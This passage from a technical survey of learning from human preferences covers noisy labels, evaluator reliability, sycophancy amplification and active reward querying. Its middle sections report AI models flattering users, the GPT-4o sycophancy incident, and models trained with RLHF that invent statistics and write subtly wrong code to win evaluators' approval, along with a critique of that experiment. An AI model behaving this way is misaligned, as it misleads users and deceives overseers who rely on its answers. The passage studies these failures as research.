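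| Method | Chat, 0% flipped | Chat, 20% | Chat, 40% | Summaries, 0% flipped | Summaries, 20% | Summaries, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
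| Wang and colleagues' DPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

All three robust methods clearly beat ordinary DPO, but the ranking among them is less certain. Robust DPO's score on the chat data went up when 20% of the choices were flipped, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance. The robust methods also beat ordinary DPO when no choices were flipped, which may be because the original data contains many errors, as Wang and colleagues believe, or because these methods have other advantages.

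Developers rarely know the error rate. Wang and colleagues recommend assuming a high rate, and prove that their method still finds the best solution if the true rate is lower. But the proof assumes that every pair has a better answer that an error-free evaluator would always choose. Suppose instead that evaluators prefer answer A 80% of the time and make no errors. If developers assume an error rate of 20%, the correction turns 80% into 100%, and the reward gap between the two answers grows without limit.

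*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate a separate error rate for each pair from its content, instead of assuming one rate for all pairs. This is more realistic, but if 68% of the recorded choices favor one option, the true preference could be 80% with a 20% error rate, or 68% with no errors. The network can distinguish these cases only if the assumptions built into it about where errors occur are right.

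### Filtering out suspicious choices

RIME doesn't need the error rate in advance. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a choice to which the reward model gives a very low probability is therefore more likely to be a mistake. RIME leaves out choices whose probability is too low and reverses those with a probability below one in a thousand.

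On the button task with 30% errors, PEBBLE succeeded in 22% of attempts on its own and 28% with label smoothing. Gradually discarding up to 30% of the choices, starting with those that fitted worst, raised PEBBLE's success rate to 74%, and RIME reached 80%. The simpler filter, which discarded choices gradually, had an advantage because its limit matched the true error rate.

Filtering relies on the reward model already being mostly right. A correct choice about an unusual situation can look just like a mistake, and discarding it would prevent the model from learning about that situation.

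### Estimating each evaluator's reliability

Voting and adjusted losses usually treat all evaluators alike. If some evaluators are more careful than others, developers can give the careful ones' answers more weight. Developers can estimate who is careful without knowing the correct answers.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay answer the same yes-or-no questions. Dana and Eli agree 74% of the time, Dana and Fay 58%, and Eli and Fay 56%. If their errors are independent and equally likely whether the right answer is yes or no, two people with accuracies $c$ and $d$ agree with probability $cd + (1-c)(1-d)$. The three agreement rates then imply that Dana is right 90% of the time, Eli 80% and Fay 60%. Two people wouldn't be enough to work this out, because Dana and Eli's 74% agreement could also mean that both are right about 85% of the time.

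The usual way to do this with more people is the Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979. It starts with the majority's labels, estimates each person's error rates against them, and takes a new vote that gives more weight to reliable people. It then repeats the last two steps until the results settle. In this example, Dana's vote would outweigh Eli's and Fay's combined. The method can also estimate a separate error rate for each correct label, which is useful if someone often labels harmful answers as safe but rarely labels safe ones as harmful.

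The method assumes that each question has a correct answer, that people make mistakes independently, and that most of them do better than chance. The last assumption is needed because the same agreement rates would also occur if Dana were right only 10% of the time, Eli 20% and Fay 40%.

For comparisons, researchers often add a reliability parameter to the Bradley–Terry model. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, evaluator $j$ prefers A with probability

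$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\lambda_j(r_A - r_B))}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is that person's reliability. At zero, the person chooses at random, and as it increases, they choose the output with the higher reward more often. Unlike a fixed rate of slips, this model predicts almost no errors on obvious pairs. Including a few very easy comparisons can therefore show whether an evaluator is careless or just finds close pairs difficult.

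One evaluator's comparisons determine only the product of reliability and reward gap. If Dana chooses A 80% of the time, the product is 1.39. Her reliability could be 1 and the gap 1.39, or her reliability 2 and the gap 0.69. Asking her about more pairs doesn't separate the two, since doubling her reliability and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged.

When evaluators judge the same pairs, developers can estimate how reliable they are relative to each other. If Eli chooses A in the same pair 68% of the time, his product is 0.75, so he is 54% as reliable as Dana. Developers can then set Dana's reliability to 1 and express everyone else's relative to hers. The overall scale is still arbitrary, but they can compensate by adjusting β. Without any overlap, developers can't determine even relative reliability. If Dana judges only recipes and Eli judges only computer code, Eli's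 less consistent choices may mean that he is less reliable or that the pieces of code are more alike.

A single reliability score for each evaluator can also be too simple. Liu and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be reliable on some kinds of prompts but not others, and they describe newer models in which reliability varies with the topic or the evaluator's background.

### When evaluators want different things

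All these corrections can treat a difference of opinion as an error. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer one answer, 40% prefer another, and everyone records their preference correctly. A developer who assumes a 40% error rate would conclude that everyone prefers the first answer. The Dawid–Skene method could likewise give a minority of evaluators low reliability scores because they keep disagreeing with the majority.

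Using a single reward model without correction doesn't treat all goals equally either. Suppose evaluators compare three answers to the same question: a short one, a long one with a summary at the top, and a long one without a summary. 60% of the evaluators want brevity and rank the answers in that order. The other 40% want detail, so they rank the long answer with a summary first and the short answer last.

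| Answer | Against the short answer | Against the long answer with a summary | Against the long answer without a summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long with a summary | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long without a summary | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But if evaluators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest reward to the long answer with a summary, because it wins more comparisons overall. A Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives, gives the same result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that ordinary preference learning follows this rule when it pools comparisons from people whose different goals are hidden from the model.

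The result is a sensible compromise here, but it depends on which answers the evaluators see. If nobody had generated the long answer without a summary, the short answer would have received the highest reward. A Borda count also ignores how much people care. The result would be the same if the 60% found the short answer slightly more convenient and the 40% found it useless.

The same researchers proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In the example, the short answer could have a high reward with probability 60% and a low one with probability 40%, while both long answers have rewards in between. These rewards reproduce every percentage in the table, which no set of single scores can do. A developer could then avoid answers with a large chance of a low reward, or let users choose how much detail they want.

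A wide range of rewards doesn't prove that people have different goals, since the table would look the same if each evaluator chose the short answer at random 60% of the time. Asking the same evaluators some questions again would help distinguish different goals from random choices.

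## Errors that evaluators share, and how training amplifies them

Suppose five people read two answers to a legal question and vote for the one they think is correct. If each person is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. Now suppose the wrong answer cites an impressive court case that doesn't exist, and each person is right 40% of the time. The majority is then right 32% of the time. Adding voters lowers this further, to 15% with 25 voters, whereas 25 voters would be right 98% of the time without the invented case.

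The voters can all miss the same flaw even when they judge separately. This is bias, and some remedies for random error make it worse. If only 10% of evaluators notice that the case is invented, two evaluators picked at random still agree 82% of the time, so the data look reliable. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates reliability from agreement, would give the careful 10% less weight. A filter that discards choices to which the reward model assigns low probability would tend to discard their choices.

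### Preference for agreement

People tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call a language model sycophantic if it endorses users' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a study of human preference data in which Sharma and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

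A newer study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds a weaker and less consistent preference in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted for the better of two models' answers. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

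A language model scored how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It agreed with the researchers' own majority labels on 275 of 299 examples.

| Dataset | Equal agreement | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap (points) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 32,891 |
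| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 12,759 |
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 18,060 |

The gaps are small partly because many pairs of answers agreed with the user equally. When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, evaluators chose it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

Preferring agreement is a mistake only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, where the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap was larger for invalid moral claims (23.4 points) than for valid factual claims (14.2). It was also larger for high-stakes claims (16.3) than for low-stakes ones (7.8). In Community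 Alignment, evaluators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a moral claim was invalid.

The compared answers can also differ in other qualities, so some of the more agreeable ones may have won because they were clearer or better informed. This is a particular problem in Chatbot Arena, where the two answers usually come from different models.

Evaluators might prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as in Chatbot Arena. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this idea, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test it.

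A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from evaluators who make no mistakes. Suppose 90% of the users in a dataset are right, and evaluators always choose the accurate answer. The chosen answer will agree with the user 90% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones may learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

### Length, confidence and polish

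Evaluators also tend to choose the longer of two answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies that found this across different methods of collecting preferences. This isn't always a bias, because the longer answer may contain more useful information.

Some of these choices look like mistakes. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used software to search Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for choices that might reflect a bias towards length. Among the 100 most suspicious, the chosen answers often contained factual errors, while the rejected ones were more accurate. These are the worst cases the software could find, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

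*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 research by Hosking and colleagues, who found that people approve flawed answers when the answers sound assertive. Chatbots have changed a lot since then, and people may have become more sceptical of them, so the size of this bias today is uncertain.

Polish can hide errors that take time to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that telling a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced requires checking, which preference collection usually skips because it is expensive. An evaluator with one minute per comparison can see that an answer lists six references but can't read them. If evaluators reward real and invented references equally, training won't push a policy toward real ones.

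### From biased choices to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how a preference for agreement can make a trained model more sycophantic. In one example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and says they think it does but aren't sure. One answer agrees, and another explains that muscle can't turn into fat.

If 60% of evaluators choose the answer that agrees over the correction, the Bradley–Terry model gives the agreeing answer a reward 0.41 higher.

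A language model can agree or disagree in many ways, so Shapira and colleagues average over all pairs that contain one agreeing answer and one correction:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in a pair. The average gives more weight to answers that the starting model produces more often. If evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when $B$ is positive. If the choices follow it only roughly, $B$ has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors in predicting those choices.

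$B$ can be negative even when evaluators prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers are mildly wrong and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth gives dangerous advice and wins 1% of the time. Evaluators then choose agreement in 54% of pairs, but $B$ is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the large penalty for the dangerous answer outweighs the small advantages of the other nine.

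### From a biased reward to a sycophantic policy

Training then amplifies the bias. As in the previous section, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training pressure. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user about muscle 20% of the time, and agreeing gets 0.41 more reward than disagreeing.

| β | Training pressure | Factor by which the odds of agreeing rise | Chance of agreeing after training |
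|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | Moderate | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.1 | Strong | 58 | 94% |

Only 60% of evaluators preferred the wrong answer, but the strongly trained policy gives it 94% of the time because that answer has the higher reward.

Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the chance of agreeing, for any mixture of answers, is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

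where $A$ is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to get larger multipliers than corrections, and then training makes agreement more common. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.5, the multipliers are 2.25 for agreeing and 1 for correcting. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.25, or 0.2, and the average multiplier is 1.25. Dividing gives 0.16, which is the increase from 20% to 36%.

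When training pressure is weak, the model's chance of agreeing with a false claim changes by approximately $q(1-q)$ times the average reward gap, divided by $\beta$, where $q$ is the starting chance. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that almost never agrees with false claims therefore has little sycophancy to amplify. This protection weakens under strong pressure. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that starts by agreeing 1% of the time would end up agreeing 37% of the time.

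Strong training pressure can also reverse the direction of the change. In the example with one dangerous answer in ten, agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections, so very weak training makes agreement slightly less common. Stronger training, with $\beta$ at 0.1, raises agreement from 20% to 93%. The policy stops giving the dangerous answer, but it gives the mildly wrong ones much more often because each of them earns a higher reward than a correction.

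The same thing can happen without changing the model. In best-of-N selection, software generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest predicted reward. If a model agreed in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer outscored every correction, the user would see agreement 59% of the time with four answers and 97% of the time with sixteen.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, $\lambda$, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. To find its size for a given prompt, developers would average $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing answers, do the same for the corrections, and calculate

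$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{\text{average for agreeing answers}}{\text{average for corrections}}\right)$$

In the simple muscle example, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.41$ cancels the advantage of agreeing, and the trained policy still agrees 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the ordinary trained policy, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two policies are), that stops sycophancy from increasing. It doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also describe using one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief.

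Recognising false beliefs and answers that endorse them is difficult. If software could reliably do both, developers could use it to reward accurate answers directly. If it can't recognise false beliefs, the penalty will also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues add that neutral answers are hard to distinguish from mild endorsements, and that a model could learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

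### Which parts have been tested

Shapira and colleagues tested the link between rewards and behaviour using trivia and other factual questions with a user's mistaken belief or doubt added. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were accurate, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the accurate ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

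They then used best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. As the theory predicts, choosing from more answers made the selected answer sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on prompts where it favoured correction. They also found that a model had become more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but they compared only one pair of models.

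The experiment doesn't show that human bias caused the reward gaps. The reward models were trained on human comparisons, but they were small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters) and may not have been able to recognize the correct answers. The instructions to agree or correct may also have changed the tone of the answers, so a reward model that gives higher scores to encouraging language could appear to reward agreement.

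Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction. They cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one.

### Over-optimizing a flawed reward model

A reward model can also make mistakes that evaluators wouldn't. Suppose evaluators compare answers of one to three paragraphs, and the longer ones are usually better. The reward model may learn to add 0.2 points for every paragraph. Early in training, the policy writes fuller answers, and they improve. Later it writes ten paragraphs where three would do, and the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, a problem called over-optimization.

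Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a well-known experiment in which Leo Gao and colleagues trained policies against an imperfect reward model, using a larger reward model to stand in for true quality. The policies' scores from the imperfect model kept rising after their scores from the larger model had started to fall. Later research found a similar effect in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

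Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training can fix this kind of mistake. But it doesn't help if the evaluators also prefer ten paragraphs, because they will confirm the reward model's mistake, and the policy will appear to improve by every measure that depends on their judgement.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for one known bias can redirect training pressure towards others. If developers remove the reward for length, for example, a policy may start using more headings or praising the user more. The paper also cites two methods that made rewards depend less on length but predicted people's preferences less accurately overall. They more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where evaluators favoured the longer answer, perhaps because some of those questions needed a longer answer.

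### The experiment on misled evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

They then asked people to judge work the models had produced before and after training, without saying which was which. In the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

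Each reading model was trained against a reward model that had learned either from judgements of similar arguments or from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. The programming model received a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
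|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper reports that people accepted wrong answers more often after training, by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (the first and last rows of the table). The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first reading test, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

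The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote, despite being wrong. Evaluators didn't put in less effort, spending an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 seconds before training.

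### Whether later work confirms it

Later work casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut each story off after about 480 tokens. In 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged the remaining text too short to determine the right answer. The reward models received none of the story. A model trained this way could still learn to sound right, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

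Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. In the original set-up, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

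They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't ask people to judge the results. Their retrained model was still wrong 28% of the time, and those wrong answers could have become more convincing even as the model became more accurate overall.

The programming result is less clearly affected. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original researchers, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. But the result comes from ten evaluators and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

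In their reply, Wen and colleagues defend hiding the story from the reward model on the grounds that busy evaluators can't check long documents either. Hiding it is a reasonable way to study judges who know too little, but their argument doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, which then can't find the right answer even if accuracy is rewarded. The experiment is better evidence about training under poor supervision than about RLHF in general, and its results with human evaluators haven't been independently confirmed.

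### The GPT-4o rollback

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval can reward misleading people, and note that this has happened in products that learned from users' ratings. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update produced responses aimed at pleasing users, which validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

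OpenAI had changed several parts of the training at once, including adding an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It explains that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

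Before launch, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because it gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, and it later called this the wrong decision.

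Testing the model with more users probably wouldn't have helped. They would have judged it much like the users whose ratings helped train it, so they would have liked the same flaw. A few experts with different standards noticed the flaw, which many satisfied users had missed.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

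This account is OpenAI's own and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A model can therefore become more sycophantic after training without new feedback from evaluators.

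### Whether strain could bias many evaluators together

Evaluators might also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many evaluators work for the same contractor and see similar material, their judgements could shift in the same direction.

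They illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers. Suppose strain affects 20% of judgements, and in those it makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the comforting answer over the other one by about 3.3.

Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it seems. Suppose 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. The usual formula for clustered samples divides the number of evaluators by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 evaluators provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't shift it, so the 3-point shift in the example would occur even if every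 evaluator worked alone.

The hypothesis is untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that this strain changes how people compare chatbot answers, and they don't know how often the same workers also do those comparisons.

They make five predictions, including that strained evaluators' influence should show up mostly in answers to people in distress and hardly at all in answers to neutral questions. Outsiders could look for this pattern in public models, but it could also appear because a company deliberately trained its chatbot to comfort people in distress. A more direct prediction is that evaluators' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Testing it requires work records that outsiders don't have.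 A company that employs evaluators could randomly assign some of them to distressing material and others to neutral material, then have both groups judge the same comparisons.

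## Deciding whether a reward is worth asking for

More judgements reduce random error, though not bias, and each one has a price. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial comparing two cheap treatments. Doctors charge £5,000 per patient to evaluate whether the treatment worked, and after 200 patients the average results are almost the same. Whether the trial should continue depends on how many people will later receive the chosen treatment. If the better one is worth £1 more per patient, choosing correctly for a million patients is worth up to £1 million, the price of 200 more evaluations. For a thousand patients it is worth at most £1,000, which is less than the price of one evaluation.

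In active reinforcement learning, the learning system itself decides whether a reward is worth asking for. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, defines a problem in which, at each step, the system chooses an action and whether to see the reward. Seeing it incurs a fixed query cost, $c$. The reward counts towards the total either way, so a robot that breaks a plate loses points even if it didn't ask to see the reward.

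### The price of telling two actions apart

The simplest version is a bandit problem, in which the system faces the same choice over and over and its actions have no later consequences. Krueger and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best action and never asking:

$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

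Here $n$ is the number of steps, $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the system asks at that step and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a robot chooses between two detergents 100 times. The better one earns 0.8 points on average and the other 0.6. If the robot uses the worse one 10 times and asks 20 times, losing 0.5 points each time it asks, its expected regret is 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.5, or 12 points.

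In an ordinary bandit, where seeing rewards is free, the worst-case regret of a good algorithm grows in proportion to $n^{1/2}$. With a query cost, it grows as $n^{2/3}$. This is because telling apart two actions whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$ takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations. If observations are free, each trial of the worse action adds only $\Delta$ to the regret, so telling the actions apart adds about $1/\Delta$ in total. If each observation has a query cost $c$, the queries add about $c/\Delta^2$, which is much more when $\Delta$ is small.

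The system could also give up on finding out which action is better and risk choosing the worse one every time, for a regret of $n\Delta$. The hardest case is when finding out and giving up lead to the same regret. For an ordinary bandit, this happens when $\Delta$ is $n^{-1/2}$, and the regret is about $n^{1/2}$. With a query cost, it happens when $\Delta$ is $(c/n)^{1/3}$, and the regret is about $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the regret is 1,000 for the ordinary bandit and 10,000 with a query cost of 1.

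A result in *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) leads to the same rate with a different method. It modifies a prediction algorithm that normally gets feedback every round so that it pays a price $c$ for feedback once in every block of $k$ rounds, at a random moment. If the original algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds is $r(T)$, the new regret is at most $k\,r(T/k) + cT/k$. Longer blocks reduce spending on feedback but slow down learning. If $r(T)$ is $\sqrt{T}$ and $c$ is 1, the best block length for a million rounds is on the order of 100. At $k = 100$, each of the two terms in the bound is 10,000.

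### Why the usual exploration methods never ask

Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore through optimism. They start with the highest plausible estimate of an unfamiliar action's reward, try the action, and lower the estimate if the reward is disappointing. A robot with a new detergent would assume it works brilliantly, use it once and see the result. But if the robot has to ask a person for the result and is penalized for asking, it uses the detergent without asking, because it sees no point in checking what it already assumes. Its estimate never changes, so it may use a bad detergent forever.

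Thompson sampling, another common method, fails for the same reason. It draws one possible set of rewards at random, according to how likely each set is, and acts as though that set were correct. If the rewards were already known, asking for them would always be a waste. Schulze and Evans point out that asking at random doesn't solve the problem either. An algorithm that learns the value of each option by trial and error will learn that every action is worth $c$ less when it asks, and will stop asking.

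A system stops asking too early if it compares $c$ only with how much the next answer would improve its choice. Suppose detergent A has worked 7 times out of 10 and detergent B 5 times out of 10. If B works once more, its record rises to 6 out of 11, or 55%. If A fails once more, its record falls to 7 out of 11, or 64%. A is still ahead in both cases, so a single answer can't change the choice and appears to have no value. Twenty answers might well change it, but a system that looks only one answer ahead never asks for the first.

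The best strategy for the bandit version is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If an answer isn't worth $c$ now, it won't be worth $c$ at the next step, when the system knows no more and has less time left to use the answer. Knowing when to stop is difficult. For actions that either succeed or fail, a computer can calculate the exact stopping point, but the work grows as $n^{2K}$ for $K$ actions and $n$ steps. With two actions and 10,000 steps, that is on the order of $10^{16}$ calculations.

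### The mind-changing cost rule

Krueger and colleagues propose a rough rule that looks more than one answer ahead, called the mind-changing cost heuristic. The system asks only if

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times \text{expected loss from committing now}$$

where $\hat m$ is an estimate of how many answers in a row it would take to bring the second-best action level with the best one. The expected loss covers all the remaining steps, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how eager the system is to ask. If the condition holds, a standard bandit algorithm chooses which action to try. Otherwise the system commits to its current favourite and never asks again.

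For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $c$ is 2, and it would take eight answers to change the choice, for a total of 16. If there is a 10% chance that the other action is better, by 0.1 points on average, committing now has an expected loss of 0.01 points per step. Over 5,000 remaining steps, the loss adds up to 50, which is more than 16, so the system should ask. Over 1,000 steps it adds up to only 10, so the system should commit. The break-even point is 1,600 steps, and doubling $\alpha$ would halve it to 800.

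The estimate of eight answers comes from the formula

$$\hat m = \max\left\{1,\ \left\lceil 2\min_i\big((T_i+1)\hat\Delta_i\big)^2\right\rceil\right\}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of times the system has tried action $i$ and $\hat\Delta_i$ is how far behind the best action it appears to be. An action that the system has tried nine times and that appears to be 0.2 points behind gives 2 × (10 × 0.2)², or 8. If the same gap remains after 19 tries, the estimate rises to 32, because each new answer has less effect on a longer record.

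The rule is approximate. It compares the cost of enough answers to change the choice with everything the system could lose by not changing it, but those answers may confirm the original choice. The constant $\alpha$ has to make up for such errors.

Krueger and colleagues tested the rule on simulated bandits with 10,000 steps and query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with several methods, including one that asked with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ and one that stopped asking once a standard algorithm had settled on a single action. At both costs, the rule "never quite beats the other algorithms" but did reasonably well, while methods that ignored the query cost sometimes did badly. On a bandit with six actions, the rule did slightly better than asking for a fixed number of steps and was less sensitive to its parameter setting.

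### States where the answer makes no difference

Most tasks involve a sequence of decisions, and a reward may be uncertain without being worth asking about. Suppose a robot has to walk down the same hallway every day before it turns left or right. Its owner may like or dislike having it there, but the answer wouldn't change its route, so the robot should ask only about what happens after the turn. Krueger and colleagues call states like the hallway unavoidable and give the starting position in chess as an example.

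Schulze and Evans use two small tasks to show how much the position of the choice matters. In Late Fork, a single path leads to a fork at the end, and only the rewards at the fork are worth asking about. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and each branch continues for several steps. Every reward along a branch helps determine which branch is better, so all of them are worth asking about. In both tasks, the robot can see where its actions lead without asking, so it can explore the building and work out which rewards could affect its choices before it asks about any.

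The value of information measures how much an answer is expected to improve later choices:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(\pi_{\text{informed}}) - V(\pi_{\text{ignorant}})\right]$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward in one episode (one complete attempt at the task) for a policy chosen with or without knowing the reward in question. Suppose turning right earns 0.6 points, while turning left is equally likely to earn 0 or 1. A robot that doesn't know the reward for turning left turns right and gets 0.6. A robot that knows it turns left only when that earns 1, so it gets 0.8 on average. Knowing the reward for turning left is therefore worth 0.2 points per episode, while knowing the reward in the hallway is worth nothing.

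Krueger and colleagues turn this value into a number of questions for each action in each state:

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}}{c}$$

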